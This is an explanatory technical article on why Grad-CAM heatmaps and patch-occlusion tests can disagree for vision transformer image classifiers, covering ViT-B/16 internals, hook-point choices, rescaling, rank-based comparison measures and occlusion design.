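# Why Grad-CAM heatmaps and occlusion tests can disagree in transformer image classifiers

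## Patch tokens, heatmaps and occlusion tests

Grad-CAM and occlusion tests are two common ways to map which parts of a picture an image classifier's prediction depended on. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, makes a heatmap by combining the classifier's internal activations with gradients of a class score. An occlusion test hides one region at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Researchers designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, whose features sit on a spatial grid, and later applied it to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In transformers, the two methods often highlight different regions.

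Suppose a vision transformer assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct breed for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier on grass, with a watermark in one corner. The Grad-CAM heatmap is brightest over the dog's face and darkest in that corner. Removing the patch with the watermark lowers the probability to 0.85, while removing any single patch on the dog leaves it at 0.88 or above. The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed patches one at a time from ImageNet photographs and found classes in which the predictions for many images depend strongly on cues outside the object, including watermarks. They also point out that most work on finding such shortcuts in trained models uses methods like Grad-CAM as a stand-in for what the model relies on. An auditor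 who relied on the heatmap in the terrier example would approve the classifier without noticing the watermark's effect.

### Inside ViT-B/16

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. This section uses its ViT-B/16 model as the standard example, which is the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels on a side. At an input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the model cuts the image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 channels. (The two numbers match by coincidence at this model size.) The model then adds a learned vector for the patch's position, without which it would have no information about how the patches were arranged. The result is called a patch token. An extra vector called the class token, written [CLS], starts out the same for every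 image and brings the number of tokens entering the network to 197.

The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network. In the attention step, every token produces a query, a key and a value, all short vectors. The model compares one token's query with every token's key, turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1, and gives that token the weighted sum of the values. If the class token's weights are 0.7 on a face patch, 0.2 on a grass patch and 0.1 on itself, it receives a blend weighted mostly toward the face patch. Each block in ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads spread their weight over most of the image even in the lowest layers, and that the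 typical distance between a token and those it attends to grows with depth.

Neither step overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what was already there:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

The running total is called the residual stream. After 12 blocks, a token is its starting vector plus 24 additions. Layer normalisation (LN) takes one token at a time, subtracts the mean of its 768 channels, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each channel. Doubling every channel of a token therefore leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so a large activation in the residual stream is not necessarily influential.

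In the last step, the readout, the model normalises the final class token and a linear layer turns it into one number for each class. The readout doesn't use the 196 final patch tokens, so any information the model uses about the dog has to reach the class token through attention first. Some vision transformers average the final patch tokens instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried this and found it worked about as well once they changed the learning rate.

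The classifier gives each class a score called a logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.84. If the second logit rises from 2 to 3, that probability falls to 0.71, although the first logit has not changed. Hiding a region can therefore lower a class's probability just by raising another class's logit. This matters when comparing the two methods because Grad-CAM normally uses the logit, while many occlusion tests, including the one Kang and colleagues use, record the probability.

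A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each activation at a given layer. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if that activation moved very slightly and the others at that layer stayed fixed. If the slope for one channel of one patch token is 0.3, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. A single layer of ViT-B/16 has 197 × 768 = 151,296 such slopes. They describe small changes around the current image, so they don't directly measure the effect of deleting a patch, which is a larger change.

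### Two questions about one prediction

Grad-CAM shows which internal activations line up with a direction that raises the class score. It runs one forward pass and one backward pass on the unaltered image, then averages the gradients at a chosen layer into one weight for each channel. A patch gets a high value when its activations are strong in the channels with positive weights.

The question behind an occlusion test is what happens to the output if a region is absent. Kang and colleagues write the influence of patch $k$ as

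$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct class for the full image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without that patch. For ViT-B/16 this means 196 extra forward passes. The internal layers don't enter into it, though somebody has to decide what "absent" means: painting over the pixels and leaving the token out of the sequence are different interventions.

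Grad-CAM heatmaps and occlusion tests are not guaranteed to agree. A patch on a dog's face may have activations that align closely with the model's "terrier" direction, yet occluding it may barely change the prediction because neighbouring patches carry the same evidence. A watermark patch may look unremarkable in the heatmap even if occluding it would change the prediction, because attention has copied its content to other tokens before the layer where Grad-CAM takes its activations.

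Grad-CAM can also produce many different heatmaps for the same transformer and image. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed maps for a photograph of a wheaten terrier with ViT-B/16, varying the layer, the place within the layer and the way of weighting gradients. Some maps concentrated on the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or were almost inverted. By their count, a single standard model yields well over 100 plausible maps. They also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and found that 101 cited only methods built for convolutional networks and did not explain how they had adapted them. Comparing a heatmap with an occlusion test therefore requires knowing how the heatmap was computed, since some reported disagreements may be due as much to that choice as to the model.

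### Measuring the disagreement

Raw values are no use for the comparison. A Grad-CAM heatmap usually ends up stretched to run from 0 to 1, whereas an occlusion influence of 0.05 is a difference in probability. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanation methods, and 24 of them held that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. What they compare is which features come out on top and in what order. (21 of the 25 had run into disagreements of some kind.)

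The heatmap and the occlusion test also need to score image regions of the same size. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between two methods that score whole segments of an image, and of 0.001 between two that score single pixels. They suggest granularity as one possible reason, but the two pairs also use different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. For ViT-B/16, the natural choice is to put both maps on the 14 by 14 grid of patches.

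Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole grid. Rank the 196 patches by heatmap value and again by occlusion influence, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each patch, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

with $n = 196$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Now apply it to the terrier. Suppose the two maps order the patches identically except that the watermark patch comes last in the heatmap and first in the occlusion test. Every other patch shifts by one place, the watermark shifts by 195, and $\rho$ comes to 0.97. By this measure the maps agree almost perfectly, and yet they disagree about the single most influential patch in the picture.

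A low correlation, on the other hand, may come entirely from patches that matter little. If the maps agree exactly on the top 20 patches, in order, and the remaining 176 fall in random order, the expected correlation is only about 0.28. The remaining patches might be ordered this way if removing any of them barely changes the output.

Top-$k$ overlap ignores that tail. It is the number of patches that appear in the top $k$ of both maps, divided by $k$; Krishna and colleagues call this feature agreement. The score needs a chance level for comparison. If two sets of 20 patches are drawn at random from 196, each patch in one set has a 20 in 196 chance of being in the other, so the sets share about 2 patches on average. They share 5 or more in roughly 4% of draws. This baseline is too lenient because real heatmaps are smooth, and their top patches tend to form a blob. Two blobs placed at random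 usually miss each other but occasionally overlap a great deal, so 5 shared patches is weaker evidence of agreement than the 4% suggests. A fairer baseline would compare one map with shifted copies of the other, or with a heatmap from another image.

The remaining measure goes back to the model. Remove the 20 patches that the heatmap ranks highest, then remove random sets of 20 many times over, and compare the drops. Suppose the terrier's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70 without the highlighted set and to 0.82 on average without a random one. The heatmap has found patches that matter more than most, even if its overlap with the occlusion map is poor. If removing the 20 patches with the largest occlusion influence brings the probability down to 0.55, the heatmap has also missed a good deal. (Researchers often repeat this with growing sets and summarise the curve in a deletion score.)

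Removing patches is itself an occlusion test, so this measure is not a neutral way to judge a heatmap. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) acknowledge this in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They define faithfulness as how well an explanation tracks evidence relevant to the prediction under a specified protocol, and they treat it as a joint property of the model, the explanation method and the way of removing regions. That seems right, because a claim that a heatmap is faithful is incomplete without a description of how the patches were removed.

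### Agreement with the model and agreement with an outline

All of these measures compare a heatmap with the model's behaviour. Much of the literature instead compares it with a person's outline of the object, and the two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because they can use the same formulas. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) uses Spearman's correlation and the Dice coefficient to compare Grad-CAM maps from vision transformers with human maps. Dice is twice the number of shared elements divided by the combined size of the two sets, so when both sets contain $k$ patches it equals the top-$k$ overlap above. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also uses a human reference, scoring heatmaps of chest X-rays against masks that experts drew.

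An overlap score shows whether a map marks the object the label names, but it can't establish that the model used that object. In the terrier photograph, a map that outlines the dog and leaves the corner dark gets an excellent score, yet it hides the model's reliance on the watermark, which is what an auditor most needs to know. A map that is brightest on the watermark gets a lower score, even though it correctly shows what the model used.

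*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a model that generates its own saliency maps. On a test set of bird photographs, the map's centre of mass fell inside the bird's bounding box 93.4% of the time, and the maps stayed on parts of the bird even when the model got the species wrong. By the paper's own account, the maps show where the decision was made but not which features went into it.

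The usual bounding-box test is weak even as a measure of location. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight convolutional and transformer models, scoring faithfulness separately from localisation. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ did best on the bounding-box test for convolutional networks and most of the transformers. Retesting with pixel-level masks showed that most of this advantage came from saturation of the box metric. If a box fills 70% of the picture, a randomly chosen point lands inside it 70% of the time. The study's faithfulness correlation barely separated one method from another, so a respectable score on it is weak evidence that a particular map is the right one.

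An outline is still useful if one uses it to sort patches and doesn't treat it as the correct answer. Kang and colleagues use two ratios, the Average Token Spuriosity Index and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index. The first divides the mean occlusion influence outside the object's box by the mean inside, and the second does the same with the largest single value on each side. A ratio above 1 means the background matters more by that measure. Suppose the terrier's box covers 80 patches with a mean influence of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.02. Of the other 116 patches, the one with the watermark has an influence of 0.05 and the rest have 0.0005 each. The average index is then 0.46 and the maximum index is 2.5. On average, a patch in the dog's box matters about twice as much as one outside it, but the watermark patch has the most influence of any in the photograph.

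## How a Grad-CAM heatmap is computed from patch tokens

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed the original heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of feature maps: one grid of numbers for each channel, in which each cell responds to a particular part of the picture. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $y^c$ for the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight,

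$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

and then adds up the weighted channels in every cell:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Each step depends on an assumption. Using activations from a late layer assumes that each cell in that layer still describes the part of the image at the same position. Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail, and their maps localised objects less well when computed from earlier layers.

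Averaging the gradients assumes that one weight per channel is enough for the whole image. For some networks this is exactly right. Suppose a network averages each feature map over the grid and feeds the averages into a linear layer:

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A^k_{ij}$$

The slope for channel $k$ is then $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, so averaging over cells leaves it unchanged. The result is the same as that of an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), apart from a constant factor. In other networks the slopes differ from cell to cell, and the average is an approximation.

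Grad-CAM applies a ReLU on the assumption that cells with negative sums belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues removed it, their localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to keep the ReLU when drawing boxes around objects, but it doesn't show that negative cells had no influence on the prediction.

Grad-CAM also implicitly assumes that activations are not negative. In the original method, the feature maps had already passed through a ReLU, so a channel could raise a cell's value only if its weight was positive. Patch tokens have both positive and negative activations. A channel with a weight of −0.1 and an activation of −4 adds 0.4 to a patch's value, so a patch can be highlighted because it has a strongly negative activation in a channel that counts against the class.

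### From 196 tokens to a picture

ViT-B/16 has no feature maps, but its patches come from a grid in a known order, so the usual adaptation treats the patch tokens as a 14 by 14 feature map with 768 channels:

1. Choose a hook point, meaning the layer, and the place within it, from which to take activations and gradients.
2. Run the image through the model and store the 197 × 768 activations at that point.
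3. Backpropagate the logit of one class, usually the predicted one, to get 197 × 768 gradients.
4. Drop the class token from both arrays, which leaves 196 × 768.
5. Average the gradients over the 196 patches. This pooled gradient has one weight for each channel.
6. In each patch, multiply every activation by its channel's weight and sum the 768 products.
7. Replace negative sums with zero.
8. Arrange the 196 values in a 14 by 14 grid, row by row from the top left.
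9. Enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels.
10. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Steps 5 to 7 are the original formula with patches in place of cells:

$$L_p = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{768} \bar{g}_k A_{p,k}\right), \qquad \bar{g}_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{q=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{q,k}}$$

In a toy model with four patches and two channels, the gradients average to 0.2 for the first channel and −0.1 for the second.

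| Patch | Activations | Gradients | Weighted sum | Negatives dropped | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3, 1 | 0.4, −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Body | 2, 0 | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Grass | 0, 2 | 0.0, −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermark | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Mistakes in steps 4 and 8 can be hard to spot. If a programmer drops the last token instead of the first, the program still runs, but the class token's value lands in the top-left corner and every remaining patch shifts by one place. Forgetting to drop the class token is easier to catch, because 197 values don't fill a 14 by 14 grid and the program stops with an error. The number of tokens and the grid size also depend on the model. The tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* uses a transformer with 145 tokens, so its code removes one and hard-codes a 12 by 12 grid in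 the reshaping step. DeiT, a vision transformer trained partly to imitate another model, can have a distillation token as well as a class token, in which case both must be removed.

Enlarging the grid makes the map look more detailed than it is. Each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and bilinear interpolation creates smooth transitions between neighbouring squares. A bright area's edge that seems to follow the terrier's ear is produced by interpolation, because the map has no detail finer than a patch. A comparison with an occlusion test should use the 196 values from before the enlargement.

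### What rescaling hides

The last step subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range:

$$L'_p = \frac{L_p - \min(L)}{\max(L)-\min(L)}$$

Dividing every gradient in the toy example by 1,000 changes the four values to 0.0005, 0.0004, 0 and 0.0001, but rescaling brings them back to 1.0, 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so the two heatmaps are identical. Subtracting the minimum can also mislead. Values of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, although the original map was almost flat.

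The magnitude that rescaling discards can be informative. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues made a map for each of a network's top five classes and treated a class as absent from the image if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and a competing method scored 60.30%, with correct rejections and correct localisations both counted as hits. The score doesn't isolate the contribution of the maximum, but the test would have been impossible with rescaled maps, because they all peak at 1. After rescaling, a "toaster" map of the terrier photograph may look as vivid as the "terrier" map.

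Something similar happens when the software differentiates the probability instead of the logit. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At $p = 0.999$ that factor is about 0.001, so the model's high confidence makes the gradients nearly vanish. Rescaling then restores the map to full brightness.

Rescaling doesn't reorder patches within a map, so it has no effect on Spearman's correlation or top-$k$ overlap. It does rule out comparing brightness between images or classes. Reporting the minimum and maximum from before rescaling would help with that, as long as the hook point stays the same. (Raw values from different hook points are in different units.)

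### Six hook points in every block

In a convolutional network, "the last convolutional layer" usually specifies clearly enough where to compute Grad-CAM, but transformer blocks have no single equivalent. Wall and colleagues label six hook points in each block, F1 to F6. The table gives the tensor shape at each point in ViT-B/16, and its last column shows whether the patch tokens have any gradient there in the final block. The next subsection derives that column.

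| Hook point | Contents | Shape | Patch gradients in block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the first layer normalisation, before attention | 197 × 768 | Non-zero |
| F2 | Attention weights | 12 × 197 × 197 | Non-zero only in the class token's row |
| F3 | Output of each attention head | 12 × 197 × 64 | Zero |
| F4 | Tokens after the second layer normalisation | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| F5 | Output of the feed-forward network | 197 × 768 | Zero |
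| F6 | Output of the whole block | 197 × 768 | Zero |

The ten steps above work at F1, F4, F5 and F6, but these hook points hold different activations. F5 holds only what the feed-forward network adds to each token, while F6 holds the running total. At F6, the size of a token's activations affects its brightness in the heatmap, even though the next layer normalisation removes most of that size. F1 and F4 largely avoid this problem because they come after a normalisation. At F3, attention has already mixed the tokens, so each patch's row contains information from other patches. This is also true to some degree of every hook point after the first attention step.

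The choice of gradients is separate from the choice of hook point. Instead of averaging over patches, some implementations take the gradient at the class token and use its 768 slopes as the channel weights, because the readout uses the class token. This assumes that a channel means the same thing in a patch token as in the class token, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. In the toy example, if the class token's gradients are −0.1 and 0.5, the same activations now give the face patch 0.2, the body 0, the grass 1.0 and the watermark 0.4, so the map is brightest on the grass.

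Wall and colleagues noticed that intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps of the terrier photograph than the final layer did, contrary to the rule for convolutional networks that deeper layers are better. They observed this in one photograph and don't present it as a benchmark.

### Maps made from attention weights

F2 holds one attention weight for each pair of tokens in each head. The class token's row contains its weights on the 196 patches, which fit the 14 by 14 grid directly. The 12 heads can then serve as channels.

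Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, used a map of this sort as their Grad-CAM baseline when they proposed a new explanation method. They took the class token's attention in the last block, left out its attention to itself, and described this as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. Their description doesn't specify how to combine the heads, as Wall and colleagues point out. The most direct reading gives each head one averaged gradient:

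$$L_p = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12}\beta_h\, a^h_p\right), \qquad \beta_h = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{q=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a^h_q}$$

where $a^h_p$ is the class token's attention weight on patch $p$ in head $h$. Attention weights are never negative, so the problem with signs disappears. However, the formula leaves out the values, the vectors that attention actually moves. Two patches with the same attention weights in every head get the same brightness, even if one of them raises the logit and the other lowers it. Chefer and colleagues themselves call it myopic to reduce attention to its weights.

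Their baseline produced different maps for different classes in the same image, which the other existing methods they tested mostly failed to do, but they found the results unconvincing. If a later paper uses this baseline and reports that Grad-CAM performs badly on vision transformers, its result applies to an attention map from the last block and provides little evidence about a map made from F1.

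Other attention-based versions skip the averaging and multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. The result then depends on whether negative values are dropped before or after summing the heads. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 to a patch and another contributes −0.4. Summing first gives 0.1, but dropping negatives first gives 0.5. Wall and colleagues list both orders as valid, and several of the papers they read didn't specify how the heads were combined.

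### Why the final block can give a blank map

With a class-token readout, the most obvious hook point, the output of the last block, gives no usable map. Call the final class token $z_0$ and the final patch tokens $z_1$ to $z_{196}$. The readout computes

$$y^c = w^c \cdot \text{LN}(z_0) + b^c$$

The patch tokens don't appear in this formula. They can't enter through the layer normalisation either, because it works on one token at a time. Therefore

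$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_p} = 0 \qquad \text{for } p = 1, \dots, 196$$

The pooled gradient is an average of 196 zero vectors, so for any image and any class, every channel gets a weight of zero and every patch gets a value of zero. Chefer and colleagues noticed these zero gradients and gave them as the reason for using attention weights instead.

Rescaling such a map means dividing zero by zero. Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent an error, and the result is a uniformly dark picture. A reader could take it as a finding that no region mattered, when all it reflects is a badly chosen hook point. (A blank map can still get a score in tests that remove regions in order of brightness.)

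The zeros extend back through most of the block. The feed-forward network and the second layer normalisation also treat each token separately, so whatever is in a patch token at F4 or F5 stays there until the readout discards it. At F3, the attention output at a patch's position goes only into that patch token. At F2, the attention weights in a patch's row affect only what that patch receives, so only the class token's row affects the logit.

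F1 is different because it comes before the last exchange of information between tokens. Take a single head and let $x_i$ be token $i$ at F1, $V$ the matrix that turns tokens into values, and $a_i$ the class token's attention weight on token $i$. The class token receives

$$o = \sum_{i=0}^{196} a_i V x_i$$

and this sum includes the patches. If the class token puts a weight of 0.7 on a face patch and 0.2 on a grass patch, raising one component of the face patch's value by 0.01 raises the corresponding component of $o$ by 0.007. The same change to the grass patch raises it by 0.002. Changing a patch token also changes its key, and through the key the attention weights themselves. The gradients at F1 are therefore generally not zero.

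This explains a software convention. According to Wall and colleagues, the widely used pytorch-grad-cam library takes its activations from the first normalisation layer of a block. *GradCam example*, in the documentation for the AiTLAS package, selects that layer in the last block. Using the output of block 11 would also avoid the blank map, because F1 in block 12 is that output after layer normalisation.

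The convention fixes the zero gradients, but it captures only part of the computation. By block 12, the class token has already attended to the patches in 11 earlier blocks. The information it gathered there reaches the readout through the class token, without passing through the patch tokens at F1. If the class token had gathered nearly all the evidence for the dog by block 8, the patch gradients in block 12 would reflect only the little that remained.

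Weighting by the class token's gradient also avoids the blank heatmap, but at F6 in the last block the result is misleading. The class token's gradient isn't zero there, so the formula produces a coloured map from the final patch tokens. The readout doesn't use those tokens, so replacing all 196 of them with random numbers would turn the heatmap into noise without changing the prediction. Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe that the readout leaves these tokens untrained. The last block's weights are still trained through their effect on the class token, but the classification loss doesn't depend on the final patch tokens.

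### Readouts that average the patches

Models that average their patch tokens don't have this problem. If the readout averages 196 vectors $u_p$ and computes the logit as any function $f$ of that average, $y^c = f\left(\frac{1}{196}\sum_p u_p\right)$, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to every $u_p$ is the same: the gradient of $f$ at the average, divided by 196. Averaging the gradients over patches is therefore exact at this hook point, as it was for CAM. If $f$ is linear, the patch values before clipping add up to the logit, apart from the bias term. If the model normalises each token before averaging, the result is no longer guaranteed to be exact at a hook point before the normalisation, because each token has its own standard deviation and so its own gradient.

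Swin transformers have no class token. They compute attention within local windows, shift the windows between blocks, and merge neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. For a 224-pixel image, Swin-Base ends with a 7 by 7 grid of 49 tokens, each with 1,024 channels. Each heatmap value therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, four times the area of a patch in ViT-B/16, so an occlusion test needs to hide regions of that size for its results to line up with the heatmap.

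Even when the average is exact, the map doesn't show what each image region contributed, because the tokens have already exchanged information by this stage. This is also true in Swin, though its windows limit how far information can move in a single block.

### What published papers specify

One ViT-B/16 can produce well over 100 maps. Its twelve blocks, with six hook points each and two ways of weighting gradients, give 144 combinations, and raw attention from the class token in each block adds 12 more. A few of these maps are blank, but the total doesn't count the choice of whether to clip before or after summing the heads. If someone tries 20 maps and publishes only the one that best matches the dog's location, that map is weak evidence about how the classifier works.

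Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the open-access archive of the main computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings or the journal *IEEE Access*, and also followed citations to earlier adaptations. They then screened about 550 candidates by hand and selected 175 for their audit.

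| What the paper cites or explains | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Its own justification, or a transformer method it says it used | 26 |
| A transformer method, without saying that it used it | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code repository | 17 |
| No source for Grad-CAM at all | 13 |

Of the 26 papers that justified or sourced their adaptation, 13 described a distinct method and the other 13 adopted one of those. Most of the distinct methods are for models that combine images with text. Only four are for models that take images or video alone, and they have little in common. The first averages gradients over tokens, as in the procedure above. The second averages them over channels, which gives each token a single weight. The third multiplies gradients and activations element by element without averaging, and the fourth is the attention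 map from Chefer and colleagues. The second method then sums the weighted tokens, which as written leaves one number per channel instead of one per patch. Wall and colleagues could not find an explanation of how those numbers were turned into a heatmap.

A usable description fits in a figure caption, for example "F1 in block 12, logit of the predicted class, class token dropped, gradients averaged over 196 patches, negatives dropped after summing channels". In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmap was only an illustration, so leaving out these details may have done little harm. The other 40 papers used the heatmap as part of their method (23) or for quantitative analysis (17), and a different hook point could have changed their results.

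The audit covers only a selection of publicly accessible venues, and Wall and colleagues sometimes had to infer a paper's method from its figures or citations. Some authors may have used well-defined code that they didn't describe. The categories are also broad. "Vision transformer" includes Swin, where the original formula carries over almost unchanged if the hook point comes just before the averaging step. "Grad-CAM" includes relatives that replace the gradient altogether, such as Score-CAM, which masks the image with each activation map and uses the resulting class score as the weight. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, treat these as variations on one formula that differ mainly in where the activations come from and how the weights are set. So the 101 papers that cite only convolutional methods are not all equally incomplete.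 The audit also didn't test whether any of the maps were faithful to the model, which fully specifying a map doesn't guarantee.

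## How occlusion influence is measured

To measure the influence of a region $R$ on class $c$, run the classifier on the full image $x$, run it again on a copy $x_{\setminus R}$ with $R$ hidden, and subtract:

$$\Delta_R = s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

Here $s_c$ is the class score, which can be a logit or a probability. Influence is positive if hiding the region lowers the score and negative if hiding it raises the score, as hiding a cat next to the terrier might. Grad-CAM's ReLU discards negative values, but an occlusion map normally keeps them.

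### Sliding a square over the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A typical version of the test goes like this:

1. Record the class score for the full image.
2. Place a square of $w$ by $w$ pixels in the top left corner and replace the pixels under it with a fill, such as grey.
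3. Run the model again and subtract the new score from the original one.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, the stride $t$, and repeat until it has covered the image.
5. If the squares overlap, give each patch the average influence of the squares that covered it.

For a 224-pixel image, this takes one forward pass for the full image and $\left(\frac{224-w}{t}+1\right)^2$ for the occluded copies. Occluding one ViT-B/16 patch at a time ($w = t = 16$) requires 14 × 14 = 196 occluded copies, and a 64-pixel square with a stride of 8 requires 21 × 21 = 441.

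When Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face in a photograph but left the ball beside it visible, the model's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to covering the wheel. So in convolutional networks too, the regions that produce strong activations can differ from the regions that most influence the output.

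### Window, score and class

A larger square hides more evidence and usually produces a larger change, but a 64-pixel square covers 16 patches and can't show which of them mattered. A 16-pixel square gives one value per patch, though the change may be tiny if neighbouring patches carry the same evidence. shapiq's *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a software tutorial, uses a 3 by 3 grid. With only nine regions, a program can try all 512 combinations of visible and hidden regions, but the map is very coarse. A short stride makes the map smoother but blurs the differences between neighbours. It also takes more computation, since 16-pixel squares with a stride of 8 need 729 passes.

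Squares also have to line up with the patch grid. A 16-pixel square that sits 8 pixels too far right and 8 too low covers a quarter of each of four patches, so the model receives four partly hidden patches instead of one fully hidden patch. If the test removes tokens instead of painting pixels, the same misalignment removes too much. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, drop every token that the hidden region touches, so the misplaced square would remove a 32-by-32-pixel area. The smallest removable unit can also be larger than a patch. *SpurLens* (2025) removes tokens from Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text. Qwen2-VL merges its image tokens in groups of four, so SpurLens has to expand every hidden region to fit a grid of 28-pixel squares.

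The choice between logit and probability matters most when the model is confident. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

If the logits are 12 for "terrier" and 2 for "cat", the terrier's probability is 0.99995. Hiding the dog's face cuts the terrier logit to 7 but the probability only to 0.993, so the face's influence is 5 in logits and 0.007 in probability. In another photograph, with logits of 3 and 2, hiding a region cuts the terrier logit by only 2, but the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27. Averaging probability drops over many photographs therefore gives most of the weight to those where the model was unsure.

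Logits can mislead in a different way. If hiding a region lowers both logits by 5, its measured influence on the terrier logit is 5, even though the two class probabilities haven't changed. The difference $z_1 - z_2$ avoids both problems. It changes by 5 when the face in the confident photograph is hidden, and by 0 in this example. With more than two classes, the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, serve the same purpose. For a comparison with Grad-CAM, the occlusion test should measure the same score that Grad-CAM differentiated.

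An occlusion test also requires choosing a class. Kang and colleagues measure influence on the correct class, but an auditor explaining a mistake usually needs the predicted one. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues made maps by keeping different halves of an image's patches and averaging the results. One photograph had the label "kite", but the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, while the map for "kite" highlighted the background. This is probably because softmax makes the classes compete, so leaving out the bird removed the evidence for an eagle and left more probability for the other classes, including "kite". Removing the softmax moved the "kite" map onto the bird but made the maps less specific to their class.

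### What to put in the hole

The occluded region can be filled with black, a mean colour, noise, a blurred copy of itself or content from a generative model. A fill value of zero is ambiguous because many programs subtract the dataset's mean colour from every pixel before running the model. Zero means black before that step and the mean colour after it.

A fill can leave behind information about the region it covers. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden segments and found that giving each segment its own mean colour hid less from the model than using one colour throughout. The gap widened with smaller segments, whose colours are more uniform. For instance, a 16-pixel patch of lawn still looks much like lawn when filled with its average green. Blurring has a similar weakness. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject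 of photographs they had blurred all over.

A fill can also add information. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note in *RISE* that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. They used a constant colour when removing regions, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. When adding regions back, they started from a blurred image, because blur exposes fewer sharp edges. Generated content looks more natural, but Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that it can introduce its own artefacts.

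### Leaving a token out

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel because its filters slide over a complete grid, but a transformer's attention can work on any number of tokens. The program can therefore turn all 196 patches into tokens, add their position vectors, and delete the hidden patch's token before the first block. The other tokens keep their original positions. Deleting the token later would be less effective because attention would already have copied some of its content into other tokens.

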